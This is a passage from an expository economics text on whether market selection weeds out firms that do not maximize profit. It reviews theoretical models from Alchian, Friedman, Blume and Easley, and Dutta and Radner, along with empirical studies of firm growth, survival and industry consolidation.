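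Slack is therefore a less dependable restraint than satiation, because a new owner, a different bonus or outside help can remove it quickly. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports an experiment in which Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to large textile firms in India and compared them with similar firms that received only a short diagnosis. The advice raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received it had opened more plants. The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted the better practices earlier mainly because their owners didn't know about them or doubted they would be profitable.

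## The argument that markets weed out firms that do not maximize profit

The Indian textile firms passed up profitable improvements for years and still stayed in business. Many economists would answer that such firms can't last, because they will lose customers and capital to firms that earn more. Eventually, on this view, nearly every surviving firm will behave like a profit maximizer. If this is right, it hardly matters in the long run whether managers and owners want as much profit as possible or would settle for less.

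### Positive profit and maximum profit

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian gave a cautious version of the argument. He doubted that anyone can maximize profit when the future is uncertain. Suppose one plan has a higher average profit but might bring a heavy loss, while another has a lower average and a narrower range of possible profits. Alchian argued that neither plan is the maximum, and that a manager can only prefer one range to the other. A manager could rank the plans by expected value, but Alchian thought this avoided the problem by ignoring the spread.

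A firm that takes in more than it spends can stay open, and one that keeps losing money closes, whether its managers relied on calculation, habit or luck. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has any gasoline stations. Those on the other roads soon run out of fuel, and an observer might mistake the travellers still moving for good planners.

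He warned against taking long survival as evidence of skill. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, around a hundred pairs are still playing. If the players pass the game on to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years.

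In Alchian's account, a firm needs a positive profit and some advantage over its actual rivals to survive. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Managers who can't work out the best plan copy what seems to have worked for others, such as a customary mark-up, and some copy it imperfectly and improve on it by accident. He didn't expect trial and error to lead firms to maximum profit, because they might first have to accept a lower one, just as a nearsighted grasshopper at the top of one rock might have to climb down to reach the top of the whole pile.

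In 1953, Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists may treat firms as if they maximized their expected returns. In a passage that Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, he argued that a business prospers and gains resources to expand when its behaviour happens to match "rational and informed maximization of returns". Otherwise, it loses resources and needs outside money to survive. Friedman argued that businessmen need not do the calculations, just as an expert billiard player need not solve equations before a shot.

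Alchian's condition is easier to meet than Friedman's, but the difference is smaller when competition is strong. The table uses the firm from earlier examples, which spends $1,000 + q² to make q units.

| Price per unit | Most profitable output | Highest profit | Outputs that avoid a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 | $1,500 | 12 to 88 |
| $70 | 35 | $225 | 20 to 50 |
| $64 | 32 | $24 | 28 to 36 |

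At $100 a unit, the managers could pursue size or an easy life and the firm would still survive. If new rivals push the price down to $64, only firms producing close to the most profitable output avoid a loss. Stephen Enke made this argument in 1951, holding that where firms actively compete, only those that have completely or almost completely optimized their position will last (recounted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, *Market Competition and Selection*).

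The price falls that far only if enough efficient rivals enter. Alchian had already called it very implausible that competition is perfect enough to make positive profit and maximum profit the same. If every firm in an industry is slack, or if the efficient ones can't expand, the price stays high enough for slack firms to survive.

### Growth out of retained earnings

Friedman didn't say how quickly a less profitable firm would lose ground. The economist Sidney Winter supplied a mechanism in papers of 1964 and 1971 and in a 1982 book with Richard Nelson. As Blume and Easley describe it in their survey, firms expand by reinvesting their profits, so the most profitable ones grow fastest and eventually dominate the market.

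If firm i earns a return Rᵢ on its capital and reinvests a fraction bᵢ of its profit, its capital grows at the rate gᵢ = bᵢRᵢ. When sales are proportional to capital, its market share s changes from one year to the next according to

sᵢ(next year) = sᵢ × (1 + gᵢ) / (1 + ḡ)

where ḡ is the average growth rate of all the firms, weighted by their market shares. A firm gains share when it grows faster than this average and loses share when it grows more slowly. The table shows how long it takes for two firms that start with half the market each to reach a split of 90 to 10.

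| Firm A | Firm B | Years to reach 90 to 10 | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 10%, reinvests all | Earns 9%, reinvests all | 240 | A |
| Earns 10%, reinvests all | Earns 8%, reinvests all | 120 | A |
| Earns 10%, reinvests all | Earns 5%, reinvests all | 47 | A |
| Earns 10%, reinvests half | Earns 8%, reinvests all | 78 | B |

When the returns are 10 and 9 percent, the less profitable firm loses less than a quarter of a percentage point of market share in the first year. It also keeps growing by 9 percent a year, so it falls behind without getting smaller. Few industries will stay the same for the 240 years this process takes. Within a couple of generations, selection of this kind can remove a firm that wastes half of its potential return, but it has little effect on one that wastes a tenth.

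The last row is harder to reconcile with Friedman's argument. Firm B earns less on its capital, but it grows by 8 percent a year while firm A grows by 5 percent. If both firms' owners could earn 9 percent elsewhere, firm B makes its owners poorer by reinvesting at 8 percent, but it still takes over the market. Selection through retained earnings favours the firm that accumulates capital fastest, which depends only partly on profitability. Firms run by managers like those in Marris's theory, who reinvest more than shareholders would choose, would gain market share unless a takeover stopped them.

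Nelson and Winter's model also keeps prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable. Nelson and Winter knew that in a fuller model, the most profitable way could change as the market changed.

### Patient owners

Blume and Easley built such a model in a 2002 paper. Each firm has one owner, nobody can borrow or invest in another firm, and firms must pay for this year's inputs out of last year's sales. Owners choose how much to spend on themselves and how much to leave in the firm. Everyone foresees prices correctly, and prices depend on what the firms produce.

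An owner's patience appears in the model as a discount factor β, the value today of a unit of satisfaction a year from now. An owner with a β of 0.95 counts next year's satisfaction at 95 percent of this year's. Which of two firms survives depends on the product

β × (1 + R)

where R is the return on an extra dollar of investment. If this number is persistently lower for one firm than for another, so that the ratio between their accumulated products shrinks towards zero, the first firm's share of all capital shrinks towards zero as well. The shape of the owners' value curves within a single year makes no difference to who survives.

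If two owners are equally patient, the firm with the consistently higher return drives out the other, as Friedman expected. But an owner's greater patience can make up for poor management. Suppose one firm earns 10 percent for an owner with a discount factor (β) of 0.95, and another earns 9 percent for an owner with a β of 0.97. Multiplying β by the gross return gives 1.045 for the first firm and 1.057 for the second. If both owners have logarithmic utility, the less profitable firm's share of their combined capital rises from half to 90 percent in nearly 190 years.

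A firm that is the only producer of something people need can't disappear in this model, however badly its managers run it. As its output shrank, the price would rise until even a wasteful firm made money.

### Prices that never settle

The second half of Friedman's argument is that once a market has weeded out firms that do not maximize profit, it will resemble the textbook market, where profit maximizers produce the right mix of goods. Blume and Easley show that the market may still differ from the textbook one, even if every firm maximizes profit given its capital.

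In one example, firm 1 makes mostly good x and firm 2 makes mostly good y, and people want the two in nearly fixed proportions, like cups and saucers. If firm 1 has too much capital, it makes too much x. The price of x collapses, firm 1 loses money, and the next year it can afford to make much less. Meanwhile, firm 2 has profited from the high price of y, so it expands and then makes too much y.

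These swings die out if buyers readily replace one good with the other, and otherwise go on forever. The dividing line in the example is an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4, which means that a 10 percent change in relative prices changes the proportions people buy by about 4 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, firm 1's balanced share of capital is 53 percent. If it starts with 60 percent, its share over the next five years is 40, 81, 33, 91 and 51 percent.

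Such swings can even destroy the most efficient producers. In another example, four firms each turn one unit of input into the following amounts of output.

| | Good x | Good y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Firm 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient. If firm 1 got 30 percent of the input and firm 2 got 70 percent, together they would make 0.335 of x and 0.73 of y, which is more of both goods than firm 4 makes. A 90–10 split would outproduce firm 3. Yet when the two goods are strong enough complements, firms 3 and 4 share the market and firms 1 and 2 disappear. This happens because firms 1 and 2 each depend almost entirely on one price, so they lose heavily in bad years, and they can't lend to each other. If they merged, they would drive out firms 3 and 4.

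In Blume and Easley's simulations, an inventor who brings firm 1's technology into a market with only firms 3 and 4 also fails, even with a third of all the capital. These cases refute the claim that selection must produce an efficient market. They don't show that inefficient firms usually win, because they require extreme tastes and no lending at all.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to the logic of this argument in 1957. He wrote that if selection is the basis for economists' belief in profit maximization, "we should postulate that basis itself". A model of selection might predict profit maximization in some circumstances and something else in others, and economists who assume profit maximization from the start won't find out which circumstances are which.

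### When investors can choose

Blume and Easley add lending and outside investment to their model, but this does not rescue Friedman's argument, even though investors would move their money to the best firms. If all investors forecast correctly, nobody ever puts money into a firm that doesn't maximize profit. Such firms then never open, so investors' foresight keeps them out and the market has none to weed out.

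If some investors forecast badly, firms that don't maximize profit can raise money from them and survive for as long as those investors have money. In one example, a mistaken investor always puts 87.5 percent of their savings into an efficient technology and the rest into an inferior one. A second investor always expects the prices that would prevail if everybody forecast correctly. The second investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94 percent of it. Otherwise, their share keeps fluctuating between roughly 38 and 71 percent, and the inferior technology never runs out of funds.

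This happens because the second investor's forecasts are right only in a world without the first. An investor who could also predict the effects of other people's mistakes would win in the examples where everyone has logarithmic utility and equal patience. Blume and Easley think it is unreasonable to assume that anyone knows that much. They conclude that the argument from capital markets is even less successful than the one from retained earnings. They designed the investment rule behind the example's numbers to produce this result, so the example proves that selection can fail but is little evidence of how often it does.

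### Why the profit maximizer goes bankrupt

Blume and Easley's 2002 model includes no uncertainty. When profits are uncertain, a firm can serve its owners as well as possible and still fail after a run of bad years. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner use this point to challenge Friedman's conclusion directly, arguing that profit maximizers are the firms least likely to survive.

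Their firm has capital y, which earnings raise or lower and payments to owners reduce. It earns m a year on average, and its earnings vary around that average with a variance of s a year. The firm fails the first time its capital falls to zero. If it pays its owners a constant amount w a year, and w is less than m, the probability that it survives forever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

Suppose the firm starts with $1 million. It earns an average of $100,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and pays out $50,000 a year. In millions of dollars, y is 1, m is 0.10, w is 0.05 and s is 0.04, so the probability is 1 − exp(−2.5), or about 92 percent. The firm adds an average of $50,000 a year to its capital, so if it survives the early years, it builds up enough to absorb any likely run of losses.

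A profit maximizer won't build such a cushion, because the owners don't receive the money that stays in the firm. Dutta and Radner prove that the best policy is to pay the owners nothing while capital is below a threshold, b*, and to pay out any excess immediately.

The threshold, b*, is the level of capital at which an extra dollar is worth as much to the owners inside the firm as outside it. At an interest rate of 5 percent, b* for the firm in the example is about $840,000. When the firm has almost no capital left, an extra dollar inside it is worth about $8 to the owners, because it may save all the firm's future profits. The extra dollar is worth $1.60 when the firm has $400,000 of capital, and $1 at the threshold.

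The threshold also makes failure certain, because the firm faces a small chance of ruin an unlimited number of times. Its capital never rises above $840,000, and whenever it is at that level, there is a small chance that losses will wipe it out before it returns there. The table compares this policy with constant payments at the same 5 percent interest rate.

| Yearly payment to owners | Chance of surviving forever | Present value to owners |
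|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 98% | $0.40 million |
| $50,000 | 92% | $0.96 million |
| $80,000 | 63% | $1.42 million |
| $90,000 | 39% | $1.52 million |
| Everything above b* | 0% | $2.16 million |

A firm that is certain to fail may still last a long time. The profit maximizer in the example can expect to last about 120 years. With interest at 10 percent, its owners are more impatient, the threshold drops to about $570,000, and the firm can expect to last 28 years. With interest at 2 percent, the threshold is $1.22 million and the firm can expect to last nearly 900 years. Dutta and Radner's theorem therefore matters most for firms with impatient owners or unstable earnings.

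In the same model, a firm can be cautious even though its owners value money linearly. When Dutta and Radner let the firm choose among projects, a profit maximizer close to bankruptcy picks the one with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, exactly as a firm that cared only about survival would. It takes more risk as its capital grows, and at the threshold it picks the project with the highest average earnings. The firm is cautious near bankruptcy because its owners have valuable future profits to lose, whereas the indebted firm staked everything on a losing bet because its lenders bore the loss.

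### How survivors find investors

Investors would refuse to put $1 million into a firm that pays out only $50,000 a year, because the firm would be worth only $0.96 million to them. If investors turned away all such firms, only profit maximizers would open, and Friedman's conclusion would hold even though those firms go bankrupt.

Dutta and Radner answer that the best firms can offer more than the market requires. Suppose an entrepreneur's project could bring investors $1.50 in present value for every dollar they put in, and competing investments offer $1.20. A profit-maximizing entrepreneur would give the investors four fifths of each payment and take the remaining fifth. An entrepreneur who cares about the firm's survival can give the investors the same four fifths and leave the remaining fifth in the firm. When a run of losses that would have bankrupted the profit maximizer occurs, this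 firm still has the money it kept, and from then on it can pay out less than it earns on average. Its investors have received the full market return, and the firm has some chance of lasting forever.

Even though new firms keep arriving, the share of profit maximizers among all firms falls towards zero. Each maximizer eventually fails, so their number levels off, while the number of firms that will never fail keeps rising. This decline can take a very long time. If ten profit maximizers and one firm with a 92 percent chance of permanent survival open every year, and the maximizers last 120 years on average, the number of maximizers will level off at about 1,200. The permanent survivors would need some 1,300 years to outnumber them.

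### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends on Dutta and Radner's assumption that a firm closes when it runs out of money. If its owners could always put in more at a moderate cost, a profit maximizer could survive forever by raising new money each time it ran out. The original result holds again if each rescue costs more than the last, because the owners will eventually prefer to sell the assets for scrap. Large companies with good prospects can often raise money after a bad year, so the theorem describes small firms better.

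A second condition is that rivals can't instantly copy the most productive firm without limit. If they could, competition would force every entrepreneur to offer investors the full value of the project, leaving nothing for a cushion. The result holds if copying involves any delay. The proof also requires that every available project carries some risk, and that a firm can't keep earning at least the market interest rate on each extra dollar it retains.

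The model's most serious omission may be takeovers. Jensen expected raiders to buy firms that pile up cash their owners would rather have. Dutta and Radner reply that a takeover battle is expensive and may destroy knowledge that only the current managers have, so the threat of one limits hoarding but may not end it.

They also leave out competition for customers. Their preliminary work on it suggests that under such competition, profit maximizers are neither certain to outlast other firms nor certain to fail. In a related model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, firms that aim to survive eventually outnumber profit maximizers, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. The model therefore suggests that profit maximization is a poor description of the typical firm but a good description of the firms that control most resources.

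Average earnings in the model also stay positive forever, so a firm that doesn't run out of money always has customers. In reality, cash reserves can't protect a company once people have stopped buying its product.

In this model, the profit maximizer stops at a fixed amount of capital, while the firms that outlive it keep adding capital without end. But that capital can be cash, so this model, like Gordon and Rosenthal's, doesn't show that firms must make or sell more to survive.

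### Hoarding in the laboratory

Dutta and Radner's conclusion requires that some people who run firms care about survival for its own sake. Ryan Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, put people in charge of a cash reserve like the one in Dutta and Radner's model. The reserve fluctuated randomly in almost continuous time, and the subjects chose when to withdraw money from it. They risked bankruptcy if they withdrew too eagerly and lost earnings if they waited too long.

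In versions where the policy with the highest expected earnings also gave a good chance of survival, subjects moved decisively towards it. Where that policy often led to bankruptcy, they persistently kept too much cash in the reserve and earned less as a result.

Ordinary caution about money can't explain the hoarding. Oprea's *Supplement* to the paper shows that hoarding made subjects' total earnings vary more than they would have under the best policy. A person who merely disliked uncertain earnings would have withdrawn money sooner. Oprea concludes that most of the hoarding came from a bias towards survival, which remained when the feedback, the numbers and the task description changed.

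The subjects were playing for laboratory earnings and had no employees, reputation or family firm to protect, yet they still tried to keep an imaginary business alive. People who run real firms have much stronger reasons to do so, though they also answer to owners and lenders. The experiment makes it more believable that a population of new firms contains the variety that Dutta and Radner's argument needs, but it can't show how many such firms would find investors.

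### Selection among investors

Selection also works on the people who fund firms, and their attitudes to risk can decide who is left. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet any part of their wealth at even odds with a 60 percent chance of winning. Each dollar staked earns an average profit of 20 cents, so a bettor who values money linearly stakes everything every time. Their expected wealth grows by 20 percent a round, but one loss ruins them, and their chance of getting through ten rounds is 0.6 percent. The high average comes entirely from that small chance of ending up with 1,024 times their starting wealth.

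A bettor with logarithmic utility chooses the fraction f of their wealth that maximizes

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The best choice is 20 percent. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 rounds if the bettor wins 60 of them.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth in expected wealth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | $78 |
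| 100% | 20% | $0 |

Doubling the stake from 20 to 40 percent doubles the growth of expected wealth, but the typical outcome changes from a gain to a loss because gains and losses compound from round to round. A 40 percent gain followed by a 40 percent loss turns $100 into $84, while a 20 percent gain followed by a 20 percent loss turns it into $96. Gamblers know the 20 percent stake as the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

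Financial markets have no fixed odds, because prices depend on how much money is behind each opinion. Blume and Easley showed in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) that the principle still holds in such markets. The investor whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate ends up with everything, and prices are then what they would be if that investor were alone in the market. If all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, the winner is the one who divides money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. In the betting example, that means putting 60 percent of one's wealth on winning and 40 percent on losing, which is equivalent to a net stake of 20 percent on winning.

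An investor with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would choose this rule. Investors with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk may not, and they can lose their wealth to someone who follows the rule for no good reason. This kind of selection favors a particular degree of caution, and the risk neutrality that finance theory recommends to companies fares worst.

Later work limits the result. In studies that Blume and Easley survey, investors also choose how much to save, and they can trade on every possible outcome. If the economy's total resources are bounded, survival then depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, so an investor more cautious than the logarithmic one can survive. These studies assume value curves that bend, so they don't show that the linear bettor can survive. Where people can't trade on every outcome, even well-informed investors may disappear.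 For example, if optimists bid up the price of shares, a sensible investor may save less and end up with a smaller share of total wealth.

A company that staked all its capital on one risky project after another would almost certainly go bankrupt eventually, like the linear bettor, but its owners could avoid ruin by diversifying. Suppose an investor divides their money equally among 100 companies, each of which stakes everything on the 60 percent bet and wins or loses independently of the others. The investor then divides the proceeds among 100 new companies that do the same. In each round, about 40 companies fail and the investor typically gains about 20 percent.

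## Do firms that stop growing disappear?

Almost any kind of firm can survive in a model of market selection, depending on the model's assumptions, so only data can show how strong the pressure on real firms is. If markets select strongly for profit, profitable firms should steadily gain customers and unprofitable ones should soon close. Since the 1980s, economists have followed individual plants and firms through census and company records to check whether this happens.

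### Efficient plants and popular plants

Few business records show prices, so most studies measure a plant's productivity by the revenue it gets from its inputs. Suppose two concrete plants each spend $1 million a year on inputs. One makes 11,000 cubic yards and sells them at $100 each, for $1.1 million. The other makes 10,000 cubic yards but is closer to the builders, so it can charge $115 each, for $1.15 million. The second plant looks more productive when judged by revenue, though it makes less concrete from the same inputs.

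Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated these two advantages. They studied American plants that made 11 simple products, including bread, ice, cardboard boxes and concrete, between 1977 and 1997. The census recorded quantities as well as sales for these products. They calculated each plant's physical productivity, or how much it made from given inputs. They also estimated the demand for its product, or how much it could sell at a given price compared with other plants. Then they checked which plants had closed by the next census, five years later.

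Plants were more likely to close if they were inefficient or faced weak demand, and demand mattered more. Efficient plants also tended to charge less, so revenue figures hid part of their advantage. Earlier research had therefore understated the effects of both efficiency and demand. A plant with mediocre efficiency could stay open if enough customers preferred its products.

The products in this study hardly differ between makers. In markets where products differ more, such as restaurants or software, customers' preferences probably protect inefficient firms even better.

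### How closely growth follows profit

Friedman's argument also requires profitable firms to expand at the expense of the rest. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, looked for this among 36,144 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany up to 2007. Differences in labour productivity (value added per employee) accounted for 14 to 19 percent of the variation in sales growth in a typical industry, depending on the country. Knowing every firm's productivity would reduce the error in predicting its growth by only 7 to 10 percent.

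Even this overstates how much being efficient helps a firm grow. Nearly all of the effect came from changes in a firm's productivity during the year. Its productivity relative to its rivals at the start of the year had almost no bearing on its growth.

Growth can also raise productivity. If a firm with ten employees sells $1 million of goods and buys $400,000 of materials, it adds $60,000 of value per employee. If orders then rise by 10 percent and the same ten people fill them, it adds $66,000 per employee. Productivity and sales have both risen by 10 percent, though the firm works as it did before. Dosi and his co-authors accept that such effects would make selection look stronger than it is.

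Profitability explains less than productivity does. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed American firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011 and compared the results with earlier ones.

| Firms | Variation in growth explained by productivity | Variation explained by profitability |
|---|---|---|
| French and Italian manufacturers | 3–5% | 3–5% |
| Chinese manufacturers | 15–20% | 5% |
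| American, British, French and German manufacturers | 14–19% | – |
| American start-ups | 19–21% | 1.4–1.5% |

The economist Alex Coad followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002 for *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* and found that growth had a strong effect on profits, while profits had a weaker effect on growth. Past profits had a positive effect on later growth in sales and employment but a negative one on growth in value added. Coad (2010), *Exploring the processes of firm growth*, found that French manufacturers usually hire first, then sell more, then earn more. Growth in profits generally doesn't lead to much further hiring or sales growth.

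Many profitable firms pay out their earnings to their owners, and some unprofitable firms grow with money from lenders or investors. Both patterns count against the theory that firms grow by reinvesting what they earn.

The link between productivity and growth is weak from one year to the next. Among French and Italian manufacturers, averaging over four or five years doesn't strengthen it, and in about half of the industries makes it statistically undetectable. Dosi and colleagues also divided each industry's productivity growth into improvements inside firms and shifts of employment towards more productive firms. In the typical industry, the shifts contributed 10 percent of the total in France, 9 percent in the United States and 6 percent in Britain. In Germany they contributed −1 percent, because workers moved slightly towards less productive firms.

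### Which start-ups close

About half of new firms close within five years, but the American start-up data show that this selection depends little on profit. The table divides the firms into fifths each year, by profit as a share of sales and by productivity, and gives the percentage of each fifth that closed during the year. It excludes firms that merged or were acquired.

| Fifth of firms | Closed, ranked by profitability | Closed, ranked by productivity |
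|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Second | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Third | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Fourth | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Highest | 5.7% | 4.3% |

More than 90 percent of the least profitable firms survived the year. The most profitable two fifths of firms accounted for 32 percent of closures, compared with the 40 percent expected if profitability made no difference. After Dosi and colleagues took other characteristics into account, profitability had no significant effect on survival. Productivity did, but it explained only a modest part of why some firms closed and others survived.

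Profit figures for such small firms are rough. Average margins ran from 22 to 40 percent of sales, probably because many owners take their pay as profit instead of a salary. Some closures were voluntary, since an owner with a good job offer may shut a healthy business. Javier Gimeno and colleagues argued in 1997 that each owner has a personal threshold of acceptable performance. Owners with valuable skills give up sooner, and those who love the work put up with poor returns for longer.

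Most of the firms that stayed open did not keep growing quickly. The median firm roughly doubled its sales in its first full year, but from 2008 to 2011 its yearly growth was between −1 and 5 percent. It had two employees in both 2004 and 2011. Rapid growth is unusual among established firms too, and there would be far fewer firms if they needed it to survive. *Where are the high-growth firms, and can Canada create more of them?* (Josty, 2026) reports that 5.7 percent of Canadian firms counted as high-growth by number of employees in 2023, and 12.9 percent by revenue.

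Size offers some protection against failure. Timothy Dunne, Mark Roberts and Larry Samuelson found in *The Growth and Failure of U.S. Manufacturing Plants* (1989) that larger and older plants failed less often. A firm too small to survive the loss of one customer therefore has good reason to expand. This reason weakens as the firm grows, and an established firm of 200 people can keep most of the protection by staying that size.

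### Profit first or growth first

Many founders expect growth to bring profit later. Davidsson's *Growing Profitable or Growing from Profits?* lists the usual reasons, including economies of scale, experience and the advantage of being first. Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, tested this belief by comparing profitable firms with low growth to fast-growing firms with low profitability. They examined which group was more likely to end up with both high growth and high profitability.

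The profitable slow growers were more likely to become high performers in both growth and profit, while the unprofitable fast growers ran a much greater risk of ending up with neither. Davidsson (2022) says the pattern held in Australia and Sweden, over one to three years, and across five industries and several size and age classes in *Tillväxt + Lönsamhet*, a Swedish presentation. A later study of 650,000 small and medium-sized European firms found it in each of 28 countries. *Growth or profitability*, an interview published by IÉSEG, the French business school where one of the researchers works, calls it a "massive replication study".

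The pattern doesn't prove that profit causes growth. Profitability tends to last much longer than growth. Among French and Italian manufacturers, a firm whose profit margin is 10 points above average this year can expect to be about 9.5 points above average next year. A firm whose growth rate is 10 points above average can expect to be only about 2 points above average the next year.

Suppose a firm has an 80 percent chance of keeping its present profitability, whether high or low, and an independent 55 percent chance of keeping its present growth.

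| Starting position | Chance of high profit and high growth later | Chance of low profit and low growth later |
|---|---|---|
| High profit, low growth | 36% | 11% |
| Low profit, high growth | 11% | 36% |

In this example, the profitable firms do much better even though profit has no effect on growth. The studies are still evidence against the belief that growth usually fixes low profitability, because firms that expanded first seldom ended up in the better position.

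Coad's finding that growth leads to profit doesn't necessarily contradict this, because he measured growth in the amount of profit, while Davidsson's team compared rates of profitability. A firm that doubles its sales may earn more euros in total but fewer on each euro invested, as happened to the company in the earlier example that kept reinvesting at 4 percent.

Growth can even make a firm less likely to survive. In *Untangling the relationships among growth, profitability and survival in new firms* (2013), Frédéric Delmar, Alexander McKelvie and Karl Wennberg followed new Swedish firms in knowledge-intensive industries. Profitable firms were more likely to survive and to grow. Growth raised later profitability but lowered the chance of survival. A young firm that expands must pay for staff and stock before its customers pay, so it can run out of cash even when it has plenty of orders.

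The Swedish and American studies differ on whether profit helps new firms survive. The American sample covered every kind of business, including many one-person firms whose profit is hard to tell apart from the owner's wages, so the Swedish result is probably a better guide to firms with employees. Neither study suggests that growing slowly endangers a profitable young firm.

### How listed companies end

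About half of any group of listed North American companies disappears within roughly ten years, according to *The mortality of companies* (2015). Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton, Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt studied records of more than 25,000 of these companies from 1950 to 2009. They found that the risk of disappearing was much the same whatever a company's age or industry.

A half-life of 10.5 years means a company has about a 6.4 percent chance of disappearing each year and a 4 percent chance of lasting 50 years. In these records, older listed companies were no less likely to disappear than young ones. Older companies are usually larger, so they should have been safer if growth gave listed companies much protection.

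Companies disappeared from American stock markets more often through mergers and acquisitions than through bankruptcy. In *Scale* (2017), West counts 28,853 companies that had traded on these markets since 1950, of which 22,469 had disappeared by 2009. About 45 percent of those had merged or been acquired, and only about 9 percent had gone bankrupt or into liquidation. If that 9 percent share was constant over time, a company's yearly risk of bankruptcy or liquidation was about 0.6 percent.

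A company that accepts a buyer's offer may have been failing, or it may have been so attractive that the buyer paid a large premium. Either way, its shareholders receive money and its factories and staff often carry on under another name, but its managers lose the freedom to choose its goals. Managers who want to stop growing face a real risk of this when the company's shares are widely held. There is little risk when people who are content with the company's size own most of the shares, as at Craigslist.

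### When standing still is dangerous

In some markets a firm that stays the same size becomes less competitive even if it is well run. The simplest reason is a large fixed cost. A program that costs $10 million a year to maintain costs $100 per customer if the firm has 100,000 customers and $10 if it has a million. The smaller firm must offer something worth $90 more to each customer, or find a cheaper way to maintain its program.

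Many businesses can't expand this cheaply. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* estimates returns to scale, meaning how much a firm's output rises when it increases all its inputs by 1 percent. Returns to scale keep rising with revenue, while productivity rises only until the 90th percentile of firms, then levels off and falls sharply among the very largest. The largest firms stand out because their kind of business is easy to enlarge. A good dentist would gain very little by trying to expand as they did. Differences in returns to scale explain about two thirds of the variation in firm size within industries.

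Experience can also favour the faster grower. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time total past production doubled. Suppose two firms have each made 1,000 units, at a current cost of $100 a unit. One keeps making 100 a year, while the other increases its output by 25 percent a year. If costs fall at Wright's rate, after ten years they are $80 and $59. If the price has dropped to $70, the first firm is losing money despite having improved every year. It would be safer if it could gain some of the other firm's knowledge by hiring its engineers or buying its machines.

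A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. If a messaging service is worth $10 to each user plus a cent for every user it has, a service with 1,000 users is worth $20 and one with 3,000 is worth $40. The smaller service has to be $20 cheaper to keep its customers, and each one who leaves makes it less attractive to the others. The pressure to grow is weaker if people can use both services, or care only whether their own friends are there.

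A firm with network effects may need to do little more than keep its users. Network effects protected Craigslist even though it barely tried to earn more. QUT, the Australian university where Davidsson worked, criticizes the current emphasis on fast scaling for treating the strong network effects behind Facebook, Twitter and Amazon as universal.

### The tire makers' shakeout

The American tire industry shows what can happen when new technology changes the best size for a firm. The United States had about 275 tire makers in 1922, and roughly half had disappeared by the end of the decade, although demand for tires kept growing.

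Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald argued in *The Life Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) that an invention had made large-scale production much cheaper. They thought it was most likely the Banbury mixer of 1916, which mixed rubber with other ingredients quickly and safely. Firms that mastered the new methods expanded, the price fell, and the rest could no longer cover their costs.

Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons gave a somewhat different account in *The Making of an Oligopoly* (2000). They found that early entrants and large firms were more likely to survive, and pointed to the cost of research as a reason. An improvement that saves 10 cents a tire is worth $100,000 a year to a firm that makes a million tires a year, but only $1,000 to one that makes 10,000. The larger firm can therefore afford more research, which lowers its costs and lets it grow further.

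On either account, a small tire maker in 1922 faced something close to a growth imperative, which it would not have faced in 1912, when small firms were still entering the industry in large numbers. The pressure also depended on customers wanting similar tires.

The US beer industry went through a similar consolidation, and by the late 1970s fewer than 100 breweries were operating. By the early 2020s there were more than 9,000, nearly all of them tiny. Glenn Carroll and Anand Swaminathan explained in *Why the Microbrewery Movement?* (2000) that when a few giants compete for the average drinker, they leave room for small firms that serve unusual tastes. A regional brewer that made ordinary lager and stayed the same size was much worse off than a small brewer of something different.

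### Superstar firms and their critics

More industries may now resemble tires in the 1920s. David Autor and colleagues made this case in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), using American census data from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales rose in the typical industry in every broad sector they examined. In retail it roughly doubled, to about 30 percent.

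They attribute this largely to competition that rewards the best firms more than it used to. When customers can easily compare prices, a small advantage attracts many more of them. A firm that charges 10 percent less than its rival sells one and a half times as much if each 1 percent difference in price changes relative sales by about 4 percent, and eight times as much if each 1 percent changes them by about 20 percent. The rival may lose most of its customers even if it is as efficient as before.

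Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon dispute that the leading firms have become more exceptional. In *Fading Stars* (2019), they found that the largest American companies had not grown relative to the economy or become more productive than earlier leaders, and that these companies' contribution to national productivity growth had fallen by more than a third since 2000. On this view, some of the leaders' position comes from weaker competition and barriers to entry, so smaller firms' difficulties are not due only to their own failure to keep up.

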